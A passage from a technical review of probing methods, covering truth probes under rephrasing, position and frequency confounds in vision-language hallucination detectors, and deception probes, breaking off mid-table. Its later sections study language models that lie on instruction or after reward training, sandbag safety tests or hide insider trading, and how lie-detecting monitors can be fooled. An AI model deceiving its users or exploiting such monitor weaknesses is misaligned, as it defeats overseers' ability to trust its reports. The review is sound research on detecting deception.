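Here $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the tokens of the statement. The perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, and rises as the tokens become less expected.

On simple statements in their original wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, also on three other datasets and, to varying degrees, in all four model families. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so the drop means that the information itself had become harder to read from the activations, not just that a probe trained on clean text failed to transfer.

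They conclude that models store knowledge in a form tied to familiar phrasing. Alternatively, the model may not have understood the altered statements, since a typo can garble the name on which the answer depends. The AUROC fell about as steeply on questions the model had answered correctly, but it had answered them in their original wording, so this result does not rule out this explanation. Translation is a partial exception to the trend because it lowered the AUROC markedly without raising perplexity. Under either explanation, a truth feature chosen on tidy benchmark sentences may work less well on everyday writing.

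Negation had no effect on the AUROC of nonlinear probes, but this doesn't show that they detect truth rather than familiarity, because new probes were trained on the negated statements. "Paris is not the capital of France" contains a familiar claim and is false, while "Rome is not the capital of France" contains an unfamiliar one and is true, so a new probe could succeed just by learning to label familiar claims false. A better test is to apply a probe trained on the original statements to the negated ones, where a probe that tracks familiarity would give wrong answers. Haller and colleagues cite earlier work in which Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test on probes of Azaria and Mitchell's design and found that they failed.

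## In image description, do the features reflect the error or the object's frequency and place in the text?

Correct and incorrect statements can differ in more ways in a caption of several sentences than in a one-word answer. The model names some objects early and others late, and mentions some repeatedly and others only once. Both the position and the number of mentions differ between objects that are in the image and objects that are not.

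The captions come from vision-language models, which convert an image into a sequence of tokens and pass them to a language model along with the user's request. An object hallucination occurs when the model mentions something that the image does not show.

### Labelling the objects in a caption

Most studies label objects with CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It compares the object words in a caption with a list of the objects that people have marked in the image. A word counts as hallucinated if the list contains neither the word nor a synonym. CHAIR gives two rates:

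$$C_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad C_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) measured a $C_i$ of 15.2% and a $C_s$ of 51.6% for LLaVA-1.5, an older open model used in much of this research. About one in seven mentioned objects was invented, but about half of the captions contained at least one invented object. For the newer Qwen3-VL, $C_i$ was 8.0% and $C_s$ was 24.8%.

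CHAIR labels hallucinations without considering context. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, give the example of a caption that describes an empty park as a great place for people to spend an afternoon, where CHAIR labels "people" a hallucination. CHAIR also counts the colour orange as the fruit. If remarks like the one about the park come mostly at the end of captions, the labels alone would link hallucination to position. But Chen and colleagues found similar trends with labels that take context into account, so this is probably not the main reason for the results below.

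### Why pooled attention points the wrong way

When a model writes a word, its attention heads divide their weight among the earlier tokens, and the weight on the image tokens is the word's image attention. Models may invent objects by following language patterns learned in training, without attending much to the image. Earlier studies supported this hypothesis by showing that real objects receive more image attention on average than invented ones.

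Zohrabi and colleagues checked this on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a standard collection of annotated images. For each object word, they averaged attention over all heads in layers 5 to 18 and over the 20 image patches with the most attention. In the pooled data, real objects received more attention than invented ones. But when the researchers compared objects at the same token position, invented ones received as much attention or more at most positions.

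Both results can be true because image attention falls as the caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to come later. Invented numbers show how this works:

| | Real objects | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| Attention when early | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Attention when late | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Share that come early | 80% | 20% |
| Pooled attention | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The pooled mean weights the attention at each position by how often that kind of object appears there. If $A$ is image attention, $t$ is position, and $y$ is 1 for real objects and 0 for invented ones, then

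$$E[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\,E[A \mid y, t]$$

Mean attention is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44 for real objects and 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.31 for invented objects. Invented objects receive more attention in both parts of the caption but less overall, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. If half of the objects of each kind appeared early in the caption, the means would be 0.35 for real objects and 0.40 for invented ones.

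A difference in means computed from the pooled data would therefore select low image attention as a sign of error, even though low attention does not indicate error at any given position.

Position might still cause errors through attention, because the model attends less to the image as the caption grows, and this could lead it to invent objects. If so, at any given position, the objects named with the least attention to the image should be invented more often. On average they are not, which counts against average attention as the cause, though individual attention heads could behave differently.

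Changing attention can still change the number of errors, even if the average level of attention does not distinguish real objects from invented ones. In Zohrabi and colleagues' comparison of methods, one that strengthens attention to image regions highlighted by several heads reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented object from 51.6% to 25.0%. In a separate test on 500 captions, an attention intervention had the side effect of increasing the average length of the longest repeated passage from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens, and one caption kept repeating "rice pilaf".

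### Repeated mentions

Comparing objects at the same position leaves a second confounder, which is whether the caption has already mentioned the object. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they mention it again. They also repeat real objects more often than invented ones, so a mention of an invented object is more likely to be the first.

This could explain the late row of the invented table. Suppose that late in the caption, first mentions receive attention of 0.30 and repeated mentions 0.10, whether or not the object is real. If 75% of invented objects and 50% of real ones are first mentions, the average attention is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25 for invented objects and 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.20 for real ones. The averages differ only because more of the real objects are repeated mentions.

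The real data look similar. In the pooled data, invented objects seemed to receive less attention than real ones, while in the comparison by position they seemed to receive more. When Zohrabi and colleagues held both confounders fixed by also separating first mentions from later ones, the difference largely disappeared.

Averaging over layers can also hide differences. Among first mentions, attention in the first ten layers differed little between real and invented objects, while attention in the last ten was sometimes higher for invented ones.

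### Training a detector without the shortcut

Position and repetition are useful for prediction, so a good detector should use them. But a network that receives them together with internal features may rely on these easy cues and learn little from the internal features. HaloProbe, Zohrabi and colleagues' detector, handles the two separately.

Let $x_e$ be the external features of an object word: its position, its repetition count and whether it is a first mention. Let $x_i$ be the internal features, which are mostly attention statistics for each of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads, plus three measures of how confident the model is in the word. The researchers first balance the training data so that real and invented objects are equally common for every value of $x_e$, for example by repeating examples of the rarer kind. A network $f$ then learns to predict whether an object is real. Let $L_1$ be the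 probability of seeing the internal features $x_i$ if the object is real, and $L_0$ the probability of seeing them if it is invented, in both cases for the same external features. Because the external features say nothing by themselves in the balanced data, Bayes' rule gives

$$f = \frac{L_1}{L_1 + L_0}, \qquad \frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{L_1}{L_0}$$

The ratio $L_1/L_0$ is the evidence that the internal features add to the external ones.

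A second, very small network $g$ learns from the original, unbalanced data how likely an object is to be real given only its position and repetition count. Multiplying the odds from the two networks and converting the result back to a probability gives

$$p(y=1 \mid x_i, x_e) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal features are slight evidence against an object being real, with $f = 0.4$. If the object appears early in the text, where 95% of objects are real, the odds that it is real are (0.4/0.6) × (0.95/0.05) ≈ 12.7, a probability of 93%. If it appears late, where only 60% are real, the odds are (0.4/0.6) × (0.6/0.4) = 1, a probability of 50%.

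To see which inputs matter, the researchers replaced some of them with random noise. The AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5 were:

| Inputs left intact | AUROC |
|---|---|
| External features only | 0.817 |
| External features and confidence | 0.828 |
| Attention and confidence | 0.921 |
| All | 0.935 |

The score of 0.921 may still depend partly on position. Attention to the image falls as the caption grows, so a network that receives the attention of every head can probably infer the approximate position in the caption. A better test uses data in which real and invented objects are equally common at each position. On such data, the AUROC of $f$ was 0.877, compared with 0.923 on the original mixture. Individual heads therefore seem to carry a good deal of information that the average over heads loses. Some of the 0.877 may come from repetition, because this test balanced only position and the network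 also receives the repetition count.

HaloProbe did less well on conflict cases, where an object's position was always misleading. Zohrabi and colleagues selected invented objects at positions 10 to 30 and real objects at positions 110 to 130. HaloProbe classified 62.3% of these correctly, against 52.7% for a network trained in the ordinary way. Separating the two sources of information helped, but HaloProbe still lost much of its accuracy. Part of the loss may come from $g$, which learned that early objects are usually real.

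### Position as a detector

Chen and colleagues tested how well a detector could do with position alone. Their baseline scores each object by the number of tokens before it in the caption, without using the image, the words or the model's activations. They compared it with seven published methods that need no training on labelled examples. Five of these use internal features, and two use only the output probabilities. They scored only the first mention of each object.

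| Model | Position | Position ÷ caption length | Best internal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.834 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.742 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.802 |

The object's position alone averaged an AUROC of 0.797 over the six models, and the best single internal method averaged 0.813. For both LLaVA models, position divided by caption length beat every internal method. The internal methods had a clearer advantage on Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, so tests on the older models that researchers often use may overstate how much position explains.

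The reason errors come late is not settled. One explanation is that the model increasingly infers new objects from those it has already named. *NoLan* (2026), a method for suppressing such language habits, compares the next-token predictions from two runs of a model and finds that they grow more alike at later positions, with some exceptions. This is weak support, because the paper treats the similarity as a measure of hallucination without checking it against labelled errors. Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models describe large, obvious objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, until later. If so, an object's size affects both its position in the description and the chance of an error.

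### Removing and replacing the earlier sentences

A method can match the position baseline without measuring position, so Chen and colleagues edited the captions to find out what drives the scores. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the complete sentences before the object and recomputed each method's score. This moves the object towards the start, but it also deletes information about the scene. In a second version, they therefore replaced the earlier sentences with text that suits the task but is unrelated to the image. The replacement removes much the same information while keeping the object's position about the same.

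If $D_{\text{remove}}$ and $D_{\text{replace}}$ are the drops in a method's score after the two edits, the share of the drop due to position is

$$\frac{D_{\text{remove}} - D_{\text{replace}}}{D_{\text{remove}}}$$

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the shares were:

| Method | What it measures | Share due to position |
|---|---|---|
| CL | Similarity between the word's activation and the closest image patch | 20% |
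| GLSim | Similarity to relevant image patches and to the end of the prompt | 67% |
| SVAR | Attention from the word to the image | 93% |
| PAS | Attention from the word to the caption so far | 98% |

SVAR uses the same kind of quantity, from the same range of layers, as the averages in which Zohrabi and colleagues found Simpson's paradox. The fifth internal method, IC, measures how strongly the image patches alone predict the word, so deleting text does not affect it.

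These figures are shares of a change in score, not of a method's ability to detect errors. They also rest on the assumption that position and content have separate, additive effects. For PAS, a high share is almost guaranteed, because the method sums attention over the caption's earlier words and the deletion leaves fewer of them. Still, the experiment provides more than a correlation, because it changes the position and observes the score.

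A second test replaced the image with a blank grey one while keeping the original caption and labels. A method that relies on the image should then do no better than chance. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, IC and the two methods based on output probabilities fell to chance or below, and CL and GLSim fell to just above it. SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance, even though SVAR measures attention to the image. On some other models, methods were sensitive to both position and the image.

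The blank image also helps sort the errors. If the model would still write the hallucinated word without seeing the picture, the error probably comes from the preceding text. All five internal methods clearly beat the two that use output probabilities on these language-based errors, but they had no consistent advantage on errors that depended on the image. A contrast dominated by language-based errors may therefore select features that miss the image-dependent ones.

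### When the small objects come first

If models usually name large objects first, a prompt that changes this order can break the link between position and error. Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first and the prominent ones afterwards. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the captions. To be fair, the researchers compared only objects that the model mentioned under both prompts.

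With the new order, position was no better at finding errors than the output probabilities, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. IC, CL and GLSim did better. The effect varied between models because some changed their order of description less than others. A user who needs help seeing small details might well ask for this kind of description, so the failure could also occur in real use.

Some other internal features add information that position doesn't provide. Chen and colleagues combined position with the methods' scores in a logistic regression for LLaVA-1.5-13B. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance equals the share of objects that are hallucinated, about 0.23 here. Position alone scored about 0.53, and adding SVAR and PAS did not improve this. Adding CL and GLSim raised it to 0.61, IC to 0.66, and the output probabilities to 0.71. The full combination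 had an AUROC of 0.89, 0.06 higher than position alone.

### Three kinds of frequency

An object can be frequent in three ways: it can be common in the training data, it can often appear alongside other things in the image, or the caption can mention it repeatedly. Each kind of frequency is linked to errors differently, and a feature for one can easily be mistaken for a feature for another.

In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) drew red boxes around five objects in an image and asked models to name each one from a list of 50 classes. They estimated each class's training frequency by counting how often it appears in MS COCO. LLaVA-13B made fewer mistakes on objects from common classes, but when it did make a mistake, it often gave the name of a common class.

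The direction of the link therefore depends on whether a feature tracks how common the depicted object is or how common the named object is. For instance, GPT-4V called a whisk a fork. If forks are more common than whisks in the training data, the first kind of feature will be low on this error and the second will be high. Contrasting correct and incorrect outputs could select either feature, with opposite signs, even if neither represents the mistake itself.

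The boxes also fix the order in which the model names the objects, so it cannot leave the hard ones until last. In this setup, position had almost no effect on errors, and attention to the image was only marginally lower on wrong answers. Both results suggest that the order of description accounts for much of the pattern in free captions. The size of the individual object did not predict errors, which weakens the idea that small objects are simply harder, but the total area covered by objects of the same class did.

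When two objects often appear together, a model can wrongly report one after seeing the other, and this error has little to do with how common the reported object is overall. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined a photograph that contained a remote control, a bed and a person. While the model wrote its caption, its scores for "TV" and "laptop" were higher than those for other absent objects, presumably because televisions and laptops often appear with remote controls. A feature that responds to living-room equipment would be equally active whether the model invented the television or the television was really there.

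Li and colleagues also covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 images from MS COCO's training set and asked whether the object was present. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly said no for 49% of the covered objects and yes for 95% of the same objects without the patch. Probes trained on ordinary images were about 95% accurate or better on the altered images, while the model's answers in this experiment were 81% accurate. The researchers attribute the bias mainly to the output layer, which turns activations into words. Retraining only that layer reduced hallucinations, which shows that changing it can help, but not that the errors start there. The gap in accuracy between the probes and the model could also come from a badly placed threshold between yes and no, as in Villuri and colleagues' text models. Comparing AUROCs would have tested this.

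In free captions, an object that the model mentions several times is more likely to be real, but in the task with red boxes, repetition can cause mistakes. Chen, Ma and colleagues chose four objects of one class followed by one of another, and gave LLaVA the correct names of the first four. LLaVA almost always repeated the earlier name for the fifth, so its accuracy on that object fell to nearly zero. Accuracy was 19% when the odd object came first and 23% when the researchers asked about it separately. A feature that tracks repetition would thus indicate a correct answer in captions and a wrong one in this task.

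### A habit of saying yes to questions about images

Many studies use yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present instead of captions. POPE, a widely used benchmark, has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects. In its adversarial version, the absent objects are ones that often occur with those in the image. Yes-or-no questions remove position in the text as a confounder, but they introduce another, the model's tendency to answer yes. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 73% of Li and colleagues' questions, although yes was correct for only half.

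Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used POPE to look for the components that produce hallucinations in five models. They ran each model normally, ran it again with noise added to the image tokens, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring one attention or MLP block to its normal output. The indirect effect of a block $C$ is

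$$\text{IE}(C) = \Delta_{\text{restored}}(C) - \Delta_{\text{noisy}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. The researchers compared these effects between questions that the model answered correctly and questions on which it hallucinated. They assigned blocks with larger effects on correct answers to a "visual grounding pathway", and blocks with larger effects on hallucinations to a "hallucination pathway". Each model had between 26 and 48 such blocks.

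Every question in this contrast is about an absent object, so the wrong answer is always "yes". A block that pushes the model towards "yes" regardless of the image could therefore end up in the hallucination pathway.

The steering results fit this concern. Liu and colleagues trained probes on attention heads to separate correct answers from hallucinations, then steered the models along the resulting directions. The table shows the results for InternVL3-8B when they steered 96 heads at different strengths, using 100 questions, half of them about objects that were present.

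| Steering strength | Absent objects called present | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 74% | 98% |
| 0 | 20% | 94% |
| −15 | 6% | 90% |
| −20 | 6% | 78% |

Changing the setting from −15 to −20 removed no more hallucinations but made the model deny six more objects that were there. On separate test questions, the strongest setting lowered recall, the share of present objects that the model recognised, from 92% to 73%. The direction seems largely to control whether the model answers yes or no.

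Liu and colleagues argue that the two pathways are nevertheless distinct. When they scaled down the outputs of the hallucination pathway, hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. Scaling down randomly chosen blocks did not help. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to about 50% in every model. Four of the models then never said an absent object was present, while InternVL3-8B seemed to guess.

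The small loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. When half of the questions concern present objects, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of absent objects correctly rejected. Recall therefore follows from the published figures:

$$\text{recall} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1 + \text{hallucination rate}$$

| Model | Hallucination rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88% → 74% |
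| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 92% → 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 85% → 78% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82% → 80% |

In every model, recall fell by at least as many points as the hallucination rate. Raising the threshold for answering "yes" could produce the same two drops. The random control does not rule this out, because there is no reason to expect randomly chosen blocks to push answers towards "no".

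Switching off the grounding pathway provides better evidence that the two groups of blocks do different things, since the models could no longer tell present objects from absent ones. But the random control used only the milder scaling, so it does not show the effect of completely switching off the same number of arbitrary blocks. Another benchmark, AMBER, also provides some support. The correct answer to every question in this test was "no". Scaling down the hallucination pathway reduced errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three models, but hardly affected errors about attributes in three of the five. A uniform push towards "no" would probably have reduced both.

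Liu and colleagues also report that restoring the grounding blocks favours the correct answer on questions the model gets right and the wrong answer on those it gets wrong. They interpret this as a sign that the model's non-visual habits have taken over these blocks. But the pattern follows partly from the method, because they selected blocks that had larger effects on correct answers, and restoring any block that carries the model's original answer will move the output back towards that answer, right or wrong.

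### Changing one thing within a scene

*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that separates weak perception from susceptibility to suggestion. Each of its 124 scenes comes with questions about two objects. One is present but out of place, so a model that relies on expectation should miss it. The other is typical of the scene, but the researchers edited it out, so such a model should say it is there. A model that always says yes will be right about the first object and wrong about the second.

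The benchmark varies the prompt while keeping the image fixed. The neutral prompt only asks whether the object is there. Three others first make a false claim about the object, which the speaker suspects, believes or is certain is true. For the object that is present, the benchmark also keeps the neutral prompt and varies the image, showing the full scene, the object with its surroundings, or the object alone. This makes ten questions per scene, and the correct answer to six of them is yes.

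Two scores summarise the results. PerceptionAbility is 100 minus the average percentage of present objects that a model misses in the two close-up views. PriorRobust is

$$100\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B)\right)$$

where $A$ is the area under the curve of missed objects across the four prompts, $B$ is the same for invented objects, and both range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Answers yes | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
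|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 63% | 89 | 8 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 25% | 67 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% | 81 | 56 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking | 68% | 93 | 91 |

InstructBLIP answered yes 63% of the time, close to the correct share of 60%, but its PriorRobust score was 8. A model that always answered yes would score 50, because $A$ would be 0 and $B$ would be 1. The score of 8 means that InstructBLIP usually missed the present object and also usually reported the absent one as present, as a model would if it agreed with any claim in the prompt. PerceptionAbility is less informative on its own, since it covers only present objects and a model that always answered yes would score 100.

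The prompts test whether a model defers to a user's claim, not whether it relies on associations learned in training, so "prior" is a slightly misleading name for what they vary. The neutral question about the missing but typical object comes closer to testing those associations.

Wang and colleagues recorded answers but not activations, though their scenes would also suit a study of internal features. When only the claim in the prompt changes, the activation of a feature that tracks the object's presence should stay the same, and that of a feature that tracks the model's answer should change whenever the answer does.

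Most of the images are synthetic, so a model might react to traces of the editing. The researchers estimated the strength of visible traces around each removed object and found no significant correlation with false "yes" answers in any of the ten models they checked. A smaller set based on 50 real photographs showed the same trends. Neither check rules out an effect from subtler oddities, such as a scene that no longer quite makes sense without the missing object.

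## Do honesty and deception probes detect lying or the instruction to lie?

A model can also give a false answer when it has the right one, because a prompt tells it to or because training rewarded such answers. Researchers try to detect this with deception probes, trained to separate deceptive outputs from honest ones. Models rarely deceive without prompting, so most of the deceptive examples come from models instructed to deceive. A probe may then learn to detect the instruction, whether or not the model lies.

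### False statements, lies and instructions

A false statement is a lie only if it conflicts with what the speaker believes. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defined a model's lie as a false statement made with an incentive, despite the model "knowing" the truth in some demonstrable sense. Other definitions require an instruction to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses labels from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies in which a reply is labeled a lie if the prompt tells the model to deceive and the model gets wrong something that it otherwise gets right.

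In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, even if they happen to be true. The model need not have been instructed to lie. They infer that the model holds a belief if the conversation clearly supports it, the model expresses it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model's training instilled it.

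| Case | Statement is false | Model believes it is false | Prompt says to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Instructed lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spontaneous lie | Yes | Yes | No |
| True answer despite an instruction to lie | No | No | Yes |
| Misleading but true statement | No | No | Either |

A truth probe should respond to whether a statement is false, and a lie detector to whether the model believes it is false. Neither is designed to catch true statements that mislead. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models can reliably deceive with such statements.

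### Truth probes and the word "not"

The early lie detectors were truth probes such as Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt this classifier for Meta's early open model LLaMA-30b and tested it on negated sentences. After training on other topics, it classified scientific statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing.

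A classifier that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same verdict, and would be right on about 18% of the negated statements. Negation therefore changed some verdicts, but too few. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem goes beyond negation. Researchers can train a truth probe only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and such statements tend to share other properties. The probe might learn "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online", and would do equally well on the test data. Researchers can't remove all of these coincidences and still label the statements with confidence.

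Training probes without labels for which statements are true did not help. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method from Burns and colleagues, trains a probe to give a high score to either a statement or its negation and a low score to the other. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes usually did this by detecting which sentence contained the negation, and their accuracy was 50% to 57%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure on negated sentences. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions, a general truth direction $t_G$ and a second direction $t_P$ that depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends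 on truth is then

$$\tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

True and false affirmative statements differ along $t_G + t_P$, while true and false negated statements differ along $t_G - t_P$. Suppose a probe learns its direction from affirmative statements only. On negated statements, the average gap between true and false along that direction is

$$2\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

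The probe scores false negated statements above true ones whenever the polarity-dependent part of its direction is longer than the general part, $t_G$. Lu's mixed direction fails on conflict cases for the same reason. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets researchers estimate $t_G$ separately.

A classifier built this way correctly classified 95% of the lies and honest answers that LLaMA3-8B generated in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepted that $t_G$ might be a combination of several features, which other changes in the data could separate. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports such a case, in which probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Training on every type of truth studied still yields a general direction.

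### Training on pairs of instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive instead of the falsehood. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert a fact, such as one about blue whales, as the model's response to the prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." They then insert the same fact after the same prompt with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They record the activations at every token of the response except the last five and train a logistic regression on them to predict which prompt the response followed.

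The resulting probe did well on scenarios quite unlike its training data, such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. According to Jayabahu, the reported AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.999.

The training label records only which instruction the prompt contained. The inserted facts are true under both prompts and the model did not write them, so no training example contains a lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that their probe partly depends on whether the scenario involves deception.

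The label also nearly matches whether the text obeys the instruction. A true statement follows the instruction to be honest and violates the instruction to deceive, so a probe that detected disobedience could also predict the label. Leaving out the last five tokens weakens this correlation, because the text often breaks off before it is clear whether the statement is true. Some correlation may remain, since the start of a sentence can reveal how it ends.

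Natarajan and colleagues found an example that fits this concern. Gemma-2-9B was prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving out information. When the model truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX, the standard instruction-pair probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may flag true answers when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

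Jayabahu calculates how often the instruction agrees with actual lying when the model writes its own answers. Suppose the model lies in a fraction $d_{\text{honest}}$ of its answers after the honest instruction and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ after the deceptive one, with equally many answers of each kind. The two labels agree when the model tells the truth after the honest instruction or lies after the deceptive one, so the rate of agreement is

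$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

In the ally-and-rival game from the start of this report, Gemma-2-9B always obeyed both instructions when talking to a rival, which gives $\gamma = 1$. No test on such data could distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 12% of its answers after the honest instruction and 69% after the deceptive one, so the lie and instruction labels agreed 78% of the time and disagreed often enough to compare the two detectors.

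With inserted responses, the same fraction $f$ of statements is false under both instructions. The rate of agreement is then $\tfrac{1}{2}[(1-f)+f] = 0.5$ for any $f$, so the instruction doesn't help predict whether a statement is false. Jayabahu also inserted responses that did not mention the secret bit and so could not be lies. On new conversations with new wordings of the instructions, a probe still identified the instruction with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95, depending on the layer, so success at telling the two prompts apart is not evidence that a probe detects lies.

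### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

The opposite design, training a truth probe only where the model should be honest, has a similar problem. In the main version of Jayabahu's game, the model replies in a letter code that changes every time, such as K for 1 and L for 0. If the secret bit is 1, the labels are:

| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
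| Prescribed letter | K | L |

The random code makes the prescribed answer independent of the letter, but in ally conversations the prescribed answer is always the true one, so training a probe on those conversations to detect either one gives the same probe.

The probe's two AUROCs on rival conversations must then add up to one. Take any conversation in which the true bit is 1 and any in which it is 0. If the first gets the higher score, the pair counts as correct for truth and wrong for the prescribed answer, which is reversed. If the second scores higher, the pair counts the other way, and a tie gives half to each. Every pair contributes one point in total, so

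$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

Because the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time, the ally-trained probe's score of 0.006 for truth on that model means the same as a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

The probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it had a larger training set. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it that the model has retained.

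To test for copying, Jayabahu used prompts that made the model work out the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the later activations contain the result of a computation. However, no model lied reliably in this version of the game, so the result may not apply to a model that always deceives.

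Aliasing also doesn't determine which of the aliased variables a probe will track. Two of the reward-trained models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the true bit, and the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on them. These models gave false answers to about half of the rivals, which looked like inconsistent lying until Jayabahu sorted the answers by the true bit. Whether they were right depended only on the question, as with Qwen3-0.6B, which answered yes to every logic problem.

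### Refitted and frozen probes

To test whether a model represents truth differently under different prompts, researchers can refit the probe for each prompt or train it once and keep it frozen. Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's weights the same across 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. The frozen probe was trained on one version and tested on the other 14.

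On rival conversations, the frozen probe's AUROCs for truth stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while those of the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted scores alone would have suggested a drastic change in the model. The probes differed most under one prompt, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same conversations. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations under that prompt, so the usual check would not have shown which one to distrust.

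The difference between prompts therefore comes partly from the probe itself. Because of perfect aliasing, many directions fit the ally data equally well, so small changes in the activations can lead training to a different one. The activations also change, with differences specific to rival conversations from layer 16 onwards.

A frozen probe isn't always better than a refitted one. Jayabahu applied a frozen probe trained on prompts that stated the bit to prompts from which the model had to infer it. On the reward-trained Gemma model, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether the same direction still works under new conditions, and a refitted probe tests whether any linear direction does.

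### Falsehoods told in character

Role-play creates another conflict between truth and the instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer questions while playing 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen from *Star Trek*. Each model also answered the same questions as an ordinary helpful assistant. After filtering by a language model and by hand, 1,486 questions remained, with two responses per question from each model, or 8,916 responses in total.

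In these data, every true response follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the character. The researchers therefore built a second version of the dataset in which both responses follow the character prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist says in one response that the Moon landing was real and in the other that it was faked.

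They then tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on both sets, counting true responses as the positive cases. The first two columns of results below are for Llama. The other three are from tests, described after the table, in which a probe that relied on a property other than truth would give the wrong answer.

| What the probe learned to tell apart | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
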